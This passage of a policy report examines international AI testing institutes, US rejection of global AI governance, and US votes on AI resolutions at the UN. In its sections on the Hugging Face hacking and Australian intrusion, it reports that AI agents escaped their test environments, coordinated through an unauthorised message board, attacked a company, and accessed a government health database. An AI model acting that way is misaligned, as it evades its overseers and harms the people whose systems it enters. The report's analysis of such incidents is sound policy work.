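These results matter for proposals to create an international AI agency. If a licensing body had set a pass mark of 90 percent on the math test, the same model would at first have passed in Washington and London and failed in Singapore. A regulator would be more likely to test for dangerous capabilities than for grade school math, and the problem would be at least as serious there because the methods are newer and the answers harder to score. The pilot therefore gives a practical reason to start with common methods, whether or not one supports inspection.

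### Two more tests, and the Americans drop out

The members published two more joint tests, in February and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both.

| Published | What the institutes tested | Leaders | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on math, reading and languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Co-leader |
| February 2025 | Models' safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Unclear |
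| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, Britain | None |

The February exercise took up the lesson about languages by testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and other members provided people to judge the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which studies each member's role in all three tests, reports that in Kiswahili, for example, the models sometimes gave part of a set of harmful instructions along with a disclaimer.

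The United States' role in this exercise is unclear. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant, but the members' full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), does not list it among the nine participants. The institutes first announced their findings on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, so the change of government may have interrupted the American contribution.

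The third test covered agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. This time the United States was clearly absent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the nine other members split the work, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two other models judged their behavior, and human reviewers then made their own assessments. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so governments that use models as judges to save money would get the worst results in some widely spoken languages.

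These two tests also show that membership may do little for a country without its own testing capacity. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but a lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth cannot fully explain this, and either country may have preferred its role. Still, a government that only supplies tasks and translations cannot check the results for itself.

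In November 2026, Adan and colleagues wrote that they had found no joint test after the third. The nine other members had run the third test without the United States, so the US absence alone does not explain why the tests stopped.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024, leading AI companies twice asked Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Congress had not done so when Trump returned to office, so his administration could change the institute without new legislation. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

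Lutnick told CAISI to develop "guidelines and best practices to measure and improve the security of AI systems", and to help industry write voluntary standards. The quoted wording comes from NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). "Security" had replaced "safety", which had fallen out of favor in the new administration after Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that February. The methods changed less than the vocabulary, since the earlier institute had also used voluntary tests and guidance, working with a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations.

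By the autumn of 2025, Trump appeared to have abandoned the network. The United States had not taken part in the recent test of AI agents. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported that officials or institute staff from several countries, including China, Canada and Singapore, spoke at an AI safety event alongside the UN General Assembly in September, but no American official did.

In December, CAISI hosted the network in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced Britain as the network's coordinator and said the new name reflected the group's changing priorities. The name also suited the Trump administration, which could now belong to the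 network without endorsing the word "safety", although no member gave that as the reason for the change.

CAISI defended its membership in February 2026, saying that it took part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same NIST statement credits CAISI with founding the network, which happened seven months before CAISI had that name. The administration's willingness to claim credit for a network created under Biden suggests that it still wanted some involvement in the project.

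### What the members agreed in 2026

The February statement accompanied a list of points the members had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight. For instance, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for errors, and report how uncertain their results are. Much of this follows from problems the three institutes had encountered in 2024. CAISI said the consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including draft guidance on benchmarks that it had recently published for comment.

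None of the eight points covers how dangerous a model must be before a government should act. The members and companies in San Diego did not even agree on whether tests should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm. They also left open how much evaluators should publish when a detailed report might help someone misuse a model. An agency that licensed models would have to settle both questions.

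In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing benchmarks, setting up and scoring tests so that results are comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, keeping records, and debugging. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", an American document. UK AISI still listed the United States as a member, but the three follow-up papers it highlighted came from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France.

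The Trump administration remained involved in the network. It gave up the leading role and stayed out of at least one joint test, but it hosted a meeting and supplied an important source for the common guidance. Writing guidance takes little effort and commits the country to nothing, but that was nearly as true of the network's work under Biden, when the institutes ran easy public benchmarks on a model that anyone could download. Both administrations accepted the network as a place to develop tests and standards, and neither gave it authority over American companies.

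### Who may test an American model

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how little protection the network offered its members. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter official explanation: "Because they're American companies".

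The security argument has some force. A model that can find weaknesses in American computer networks puts them at risk until someone fixes the weaknesses, and sharing the model adds another place it could leak from. But Britain was a close ally, coordinated the network, and had tested Claude jointly with the United States in 2024. It had no agreement it could invoke to get the models, since its institute has access only as long as the companies, and in practice Washington, are willing.

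On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters took this as a sign of a softer position on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Other members meanwhile made their own arrangements. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Seoul statement's signatories had envisaged these activities, among others, for the whole group. Germany, which signed that statement but was not a founding member of the network, decided in June 2026 to create its own institute and have it work with foreign partners on common standards,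 according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026).

CAISI may have less to offer its partners than it did at the start of the year. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the same story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Published methods were the clearest American contribution to the network in 2026. The members' next guidance will emphasize AI agents, the subject of the joint test that the United States missed.

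## The Trump administration's case against global governance of AI

The Trump administration kept its seat in the network of AI testing institutes while its officials told other governments that the United States rejects "global governance" of AI. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because officials have used the phrase inconsistently. In some speeches it means an authority that could control AI developers, while in others it seems to include forums where governments only talk.

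### What officials rejected, from Paris to New York

| Date | Speaker or text | Rejected | Accepted or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vance, Paris | Excessive regulation, including foreign rules aimed at US companies | International rules that foster AI |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Efforts that bring burdensome rules, cultural agendas or Chinese influence | Cooperation among like-minded nations |
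| 24 September 2025 | Kratsios, Security Council | Centralized control and global governance by international bodies | Cooperation between states; AI exports |
| 20 February 2026 | Kratsios, New Delhi | Global governance of AI, without qualification | Local rules; AI exports |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump, General Assembly | A "globalist scheme" to control AI | Monitoring by the US Justice Department |
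| 23 September 2026 | Kratsios, Security Council | A pause; dialogue that drifts toward global governance | Dialogue |
| November 2026 | Trump | "Robust regulation" | Guardrails that do not leave the US far behind China |

At the Paris summit, where the United States declined to sign the joint declaration, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that overregulation would deter innovators and criticized foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Vance was attacking the European style of regulation, not all international rules. He also asked for international regimes that "foster the creation of AI technologies rather than strangle it", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Vice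 President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The free-market think tank welcomed the speech and saw it as an opening for Europe.

The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the passage on international efforts, which begins by supporting cooperation among like-minded nations. The plan then objects that too many such efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas foreign to American values, and that Chinese companies have influenced some of them in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called on officials to argue for the American approach inside diplomatic and standard-setting bodies rather than withdraw from them. CAISI repeated this wording when it defended its membership of the testing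 network.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the best-known statement of this position at a Security Council debate that South Korea convened on 24 September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he preferred free citizens, cooperation between statesmen, and independent nations. He described social equity, "climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endangered progress. On military and intelligence uses of AI, he promised to meet the standards of American law and did not mention international law.

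Kratsios may have used "centralized control" and "global governance" to mean the same thing, in which case he was rejecting an international AI agency and little else. If he meant them separately, he may also have been rejecting much looser arrangements. The United States kept closer to the narrower reading in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it called efforts to "control AI" through global bodies counterproductive and offered to work with other countries on innovation.

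In New Delhi, Kratsios said without qualification, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He presented this as something the administration had said many times, although his statement at the Security Council had been narrower. He also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". This objection was not about central control, since the Dialogue has no power over any company or country.

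In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, sounded more flexible. He told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov reported that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Helberg said they had not yet decided.

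AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN by the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. Delegations raised it in 128 of 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 22 September, António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging dangers. Trump spoke later that day. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

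The next day, France convened the Security Council for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. According to a Chinese-language news report, Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He then gave his warning about the "drift toward global governance". Unlike in his New Delhi speech, he allowed that governments might usefully discuss AI at the UN, provided they went no further than discussion.

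Trump's remarks in November were harder to reconcile. Early in the month, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He may have been distinguishing light rules from heavy ones, though he did not say which rules he would consider light.

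### A possible exception for biological weapons

Trump himself made the proposal that least fits this position. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's first Security Council speech, he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

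The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, because it doubted they would catch violators and feared they would expose the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies. Kratsios's colleagues could raise similar objections to inspecting AI companies.

The proposal is only a partial exception, because inspectors would use AI to monitor biological work and would not inspect AI developers. Still, Trump was suggesting that states could verify a ban on a dangerous technology across borders, with UN help, and that AI might make this easier. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar proposal to the Security Council. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological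 weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### The argument

No official has set out the whole case in one place, but the speeches contain an argument with roughly these premises:

1. Central bodies slow down a technology that will bring great benefits.
2. They serve other agendas, including Beijing's.
3. Rules should come from national governments that answer to their own people.
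4. The country that leads in AI loses most from common limits.
5. National law and chosen partners can handle the risks.

Officials have stated most of these premises openly but have mainly implied the one about the leader's losses, for instance in Trump's condition about China. The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because a global body could be slow, biased and expensive for Americans and still be worth having if nothing else could deal with the dangers.

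### Would a central body slow AI down?

Kratsios's preferred precedent is nuclear power, which he described in New Delhi as a foundation for a future of abundance that the world had abandoned for decades. He did not want the world to do the same with AI. R Street instead cites Europe, where it thinks layers of restrictive policy have discouraged investment and left the continent without leading technology companies.

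Neither case clearly supports the premise. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against nuclear power, so a government that wanted to protect AI from the same fate might want more safety work. The European case is closer to global governance, since the EU makes laws that bind its member states, but its AI Act took effect only in August 2024, when American companies were already well ahead.

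Statements by AI company leaders have also complicated the administration's case. In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Their companies would seem to gain most from speed. If these leaders think frontier AI is developing too fast, the slowdown from a common rule may be a benefit as well as a drawback.

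Before the executives spoke, Vance and Kratsios had both argued that restrictions protect incumbents, since a large company can afford lawyers and audits that would ruin a small one. On that view, the companies leading the race would naturally want everyone to slow down. The suspicion is reasonable, especially about licensing. It applies less well to Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, distributes other developers' models and is not a frontier laboratory. According to Shang and Tan, he too told the Security Council that rapid progress was creating risks and regulatory challenges.

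Kratsios also conceded in New Delhi that a lack of public trust was one of two main limits on American adoption of AI, and that policy frameworks to safeguard the public were necessary to earn that trust. He meant national frameworks, but once he grants that some rules speed up adoption, the objection to an international rule has to be about its content or who wrote it.

### Whose agenda would it serve?

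Chinese officials' own statements give the fear of Chinese influence a basis. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke just before Kratsios at the Council in 2025. He supported a "central role" for the UN in AI governance and welcomed its new panel and dialogue. He also told governments to reject decoupling and the building of "high fences around a small yard", a criticism of American controls on chip exports. He promised developing countries 200 training programs and mentioned China's proposal for its own AI cooperation organization. Chinese diplomats clearly hope to use global forums to oppose American trade policy and win support.

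A critic could answer that Chinese efforts to shape surveillance standards will continue whether or not Americans take part, and will meet less opposition if they don't. Biden's State Department was also worried about these standards and chose to work on them with allies inside UN agencies. Supporters of the Trump approach can reply that attendance gives legitimacy to bodies in which the United States has one of 193 votes. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argues that the UN has long tried to pre-empt the field of AI governance, at times with the Biden administration's help. Yet the Action Plan also proposed countering Chinese influence from inside such bodies. The danger of that influence is therefore a stronger reason to contest what these bodies do than to oppose their existence.

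Kratsios also told the Council that broad regulation encourages centralization, and so increases the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". Many of the other speakers at that meeting also feared concentrated power, but they were worried about the power of those who control advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who briefed the Council, warned that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals a decisive advantage. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies held so much power over everyone else.

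The administration's charge that global bodies serve particular interests can also be made against American policy. Its 2025 order on AI exports aims at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A government may prefer its own influence to China's, but other governments will see the United States as an interested party when it makes this charge.

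### Who should make the rules?

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that rules for AI have to suit the people who live under them, and so "must be local". This may be the most widely appealing part of the case, because countries differ over free speech, privacy and religion, and voters can remove a national government but not a UN official. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises him for telling the UN, respectfully but firmly, that it would not dictate American policy.

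UN officials deny that they want to regulate AI themselves. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in September 2025 that regulation stays in sovereign jurisdictions. If so, much of Kratsios's speech opposed a proposal that the UN had not made. But Guterres gave him some reason for concern at the same meeting by calling for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", mainly for military AI.

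A deeper problem with this case is that American AI affects people who cannot vote in American elections. By Kratsios's own figures, a billion people use the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them from other countries. Altman told the Council in 2026 that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The principle of accountability that Kratsios uses against the UN would seem to give Indians or Australians some say over systems built in California.

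The administration can reply that foreign governments are free to regulate AI within their own borders, but its record on that point is mixed. Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign rules that put more pressure on American companies. In April 2026 Helberg warned an audience in Brussels that European regulation was driving American companies away. Helberg's warning is compatible with respect for sovereignty, since a country can make a rule and accept the market's response. Vance's refusal is much harder to reconcile with it, although he could say that he was objecting to discrimination against American companies rather than to regulation as such.

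The appeal to national rules would also be stronger if the federal government were writing more of them. Kratsios wants Congress to pass a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property and prevents censorship, but none of these goals directly concerns AI agents that escape from their tests. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulations. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and contrasts Trump even with Xi Jinping.

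The Trump administration is less isolated on sovereignty. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that each state should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control. He also wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments.

### What the leader would lose

A worldwide limit on frontier AI would constrain American companies first. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest of these companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that American services outperformed their competitors in nearly every application. With such a lead, the United States might seem to have little reason to accept a limit its rivals have not yet reached.

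The United States might also have the best reason to support a common limit on AI, because the limit would stop rivals from catching up and the leader usually has the most influence over where it is set. American companies would no longer have to cut corners on safety for fear that a Chinese competitor would soon overtake them. They also have the most to lose from an accident, since the public would blame their products first.

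These advantages disappear if other countries cheat. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that governments may not trust one another, so agreements on AI need verification technology, as in nuclear arms control. Work on both software and hardware for this was under way. Amodei called in 2026 for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify compliance. Until such systems work, an American president can fairly say that a common limit would in practice bind the United States more than China. The premise is therefore strong today, but money and research might solve the technical problem it rests on.

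Delangue told the Council that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, his company defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The incident is evidence against restrictions that only Americans observe, and supporters of the administration could cite it as proof that restraint at home sends customers to China. Restrictions that also bound Chinese developers would not have had that effect.

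### The hacking of Hugging Face

The attack that Delangue described is a hard case for the claim that national law and chosen partners are enough. The OpenAI agents that escaped their testing environments in July 2026 worked as a swarm and coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a brief the UN's scientific panel published as the General Assembly opened.

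In some ways the incident supports the administration's case. The developer and the victim were both American companies, so American investigators and courts could reach both. An international agency is unlikely to have responded faster than the victim, which defended itself with tools it could get immediately. Congress is also free to require stronger test environments or prompt reports of escapes.

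American policy at the time was weaker. The order Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to volunteer their models for government review before public release. Agents that escape during testing can do damage before that review. But a better national policy could close this gap.

Incidents are harder to deal with when the victim is abroad. On the day of the 2026 Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed a database of health statistics. Australia can apply its own criminal law, but it cannot send inspectors into OpenAI's offices, so it depends on help from the company or the US government.

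IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at a summit of American partners that June, Helberg promoted "innovation sovereignty", to be pursued through partnerships among free-market economies. A small group could share sensitive details that no government would give to all 193 UN members. Australia, as a close ally, could arrange to get prompt warnings of intrusions under this approach. A country outside the group would benefit less, and might learn of an intrusion only when its systems failed.

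The danger is greater for a rival. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. The administration seems to have recognized this, since it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents in the same month as the Council meeting. China is not a chosen partner in Helberg's sense, so Washington has accepted that, at least for incidents, it must deal with governments it does not trust.

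Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. Axios (2025) adds that if AI disasters happen, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them. A defender of the administration could answer that a state would hide a secret weapons program from a UN agency too, and that good intelligence and strong defenses would protect the country better than a treaty. This is probably right about determined states. It is less convincing about accidents, because the country at fault may be willing to warn others but have no agreed way to do so.

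At the 2026 meeting, Bengio and Altman asked for modest measures that a body could carry out without licensing models. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted rapid reporting and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share news of threats.

### Panels, forums and the fear of drift

Most of the administration's argument is about control, but the two new UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, do not control anything. Guterres told the Council in 2025 that they would connect science with policy and include every country in the discussion. The panel's research summaries do not slow down laboratories, and governments can ignore what they hear at the Dialogue. Of the five premises, only the one about other agendas clearly applies to both bodies, since even a scientific summary can be slanted.

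Kratsios said in New Delhi that international efforts are either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. An assessment of evidence may be neither. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident gave governments, including those without experts to investigate it themselves, a common account of what the agents had done. That is useful even though it obliges nobody to act. Its value depends on its accuracy, and a government that suspects bias can say so and publish its own findings.

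The warning about "drift" is the administration's best answer, because it concerns what such bodies may become. Officials have some reason to expect a scientific panel to create demand for a treaty. Guterres praised the panel and the dialogue in the same 2025 speech in which he asked for global regulatory frameworks. At the 2026 meeting, France's foreign minister urged countries to make common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Climate policy followed a similar path, with governments setting up the IPCC in 1988 and adopting a climate treaty in 1992.

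Yet discussion is unlikely to lead to a body with inspection rights in California unless an American government agrees. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on emissions even though it had joined the first climate treaty. It also has a veto in the Security Council. Governments are divided over whether the Council should have any role in AI, as the Stimson Center observed after the 2025 debate.

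Softer kinds of drift do not need American consent. A UN panel could popularize a definition of dangerous AI, other countries could write it into law, and American companies would then have to meet it to sell there. The administration has good reason to care about this, but staying away would not prevent it and would leave the wording to others. The fear of drift is a better reason to insist on narrow mandates and non-binding texts than to oppose every panel and forum. If the administration opposed every body whose work might be adopted into foreign law, it would also have to oppose the network of testing institutes, whose shared methods it has helped write.

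## How the United States has voted on AI in the UN General Assembly

Under Biden, the United States joined the consensus on all three of the General Assembly's main AI texts. In August 2025, the Trump administration let the Assembly create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, but put on record that it considered the panel non-binding. Six months later, it forced a vote on the panel's members and was one of only two countries to vote no, although the panel's mandate had not changed.

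### How the Assembly adopts a text

A resolution begins as a draft that one or more governments circulate. Other governments can co-sponsor it, which shows support but creates no extra duty. Many drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, each of which includes all 193 members. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economics and development. If a committee approves a draft, the full Assembly must still approve it. Some drafts, including the one that created the UN scientific panel, go straight to the full Assembly.

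The Assembly's president usually asks whether members wish to adopt a draft, and if nobody objects, it passes by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a government that dislikes a text may stay silent. Any member can instead request a recorded vote, which shows how each country voted. Most texts then pass if they get more yes votes than no votes, and abstentions do not count. Delegates may explain their positions before or after the decision. They can also "dissociate" their country from particular paragraphs, which records their disagreement without changing the text.

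These resolutions are only recommendations, so they don't bind states or companies such as OpenAI. The Assembly does have authority over the UN itself, so it can assign work to the Secretary-General, set up a panel, appoint its members and approve a budget that every country must help pay.

| Date | Text | What it does | US action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Sets out principles | Drafted it | Consensus |
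| 1 July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building | Encourages help for developing countries | Joined consensus | Consensus |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Promises a scientific panel and a dialogue | Joined consensus | Consensus |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution on the panel and Dialogue | Creates both | Joined consensus, with objections | Consensus |
| 6 November 2025 | Military AI (First Committee) | Arranges a three-day meeting of states | Voted no | 166–5, 5 abstentions |
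| 6 November 2025 | AI in nuclear command (First Committee) | Urges human control and study of the risks | Voted no | 115–8, 44 abstentions |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | Names its 40 members | Requested the vote and voted no | 117–2, 2 abstentions |
| Late November 2026 | Russian-drafted text on AI governance (Second Committee) | Affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI | Objected; apparently voted no | 79–57, 47 abstentions |

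### Three texts under Biden

The American resolution of March 2024 called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for respect for human rights in its design and use, but created no institution. eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that it had more than 120 co-sponsors. UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asking members to use AI "to advance shared priorities around sustainable development". Her successors later objected to that kind of language.

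China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. It encouraged countries to help poorer ones gain the skills and equipment to use AI, and it too created no new body. Neither the United States nor China blocked the other's resolution, which was easier because both resolutions required little.

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 was the first of these texts in which governments promised new institutions. Earlier that month, according to CSIS, a UN advisory body had recommended a scientific panel on AI, comparable to existing UN efforts on climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Governments accepted both ideas in the Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Biden administration joined the consensus, thereby accepting one global institution for assessing the science and another for exchanging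 views. But governments still had to decide who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue would produce, and Trump's diplomats did most of that negotiating for the United States.

### August 2025: consensus with objections

Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of negotiations. Under the resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one report a year and shorter briefs as needed. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither body may deal with military AI.

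The two co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary of it, which governments do not have to negotiate. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are also to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The results will contribute to the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact.

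The United States objected to this step. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), the American delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for bringing the text to consensus, then said it was not "necessary to agree to areas of common understanding" through consultations between governments. The delegate said that doing so would be inconsistent with keeping the Dialogue "a place for open and frank discussions".

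The United States accepted the exchange of views but opposed a step that could lead to a negotiated text, which governments might later use as a basis for standards. It also accepted the panel's assessment of the science, on the understanding that the panel was a "non-binding international independent scientific process". A list of shared priorities is still far from being a standard, and further from an inspection. But the American point about frankness has some merit, because diplomats who expect to negotiate a document tend to guard their words.

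Paragraph 8 was already a compromise, because other governments had wanted more. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, had asked for a clear outcome from the Dialogue, and Iran regretted that the resolution did not provide for a negotiated outcome every two years. The American explanation did not remove the paragraph, and the co-chairs can hold the consultations whether or not the United States attends.

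The United States also had complaints that were not specific to AI. It dissociated itself from references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty and education. The delegate called the plan behind the goals "soft global governance". Edward Heartney, another American diplomat, had used the same phrase months earlier in remarks on a resolution about peaceful coexistence, according to KOB's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals*. The United States also called a vote on a UN science and technology resolution because the text mentioned the goals, climate and gender, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*. That resolution had passed by consensus for two decades.

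The United States probably chose deliberately not to request a vote on the AI resolution. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it, so American diplomats were evidently willing to stand alone. Argentina went further than the United States on AI and dissociated itself from the whole resolution.

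### The military votes

Ten weeks later, the United States voted against a First Committee resolution to bring governments together for three days in 2026 to exchange views on military AI and consider next steps. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the committee approved the resolution, under which the UN's disarmament office would summarize the talks. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden.

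In its explanation, the US delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global governance regime with centralized control over AI. Kratsios made much the same argument about "drift" to the Security Council the following September. This argument is hard to reconcile with the American position in August, because a three-day meeting of governments has no more power than the Dialogue. The administration could have argued that military AI is too sensitive for such a forum, or that other bodies already discuss it, as Russia had said in August. But the reason it gave, as quoted by Klare, would apply to almost any meeting about AI.

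The second resolution dealt with AI in nuclear command and control systems. It encouraged governments to examine the dangers together and called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of the weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on a similar principle a year earlier. The United States voted against the resolution, but this does not prove that the Trump administration wants machines to make such decisions, since a government can accept the principle and still not want the General Assembly involved in its nuclear forces. The 44 abstentions suggest that many other governments also had doubts about this text, whereas very few had doubts about the first.

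### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly voted on the 40 people António Guterres had recommended for the panel. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay voted no with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

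Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US Mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" that went beyond the UN's competence, and said the UN could not dictate how countries govern AI. She said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. She offered American support for cooperation among like-minded countries instead.

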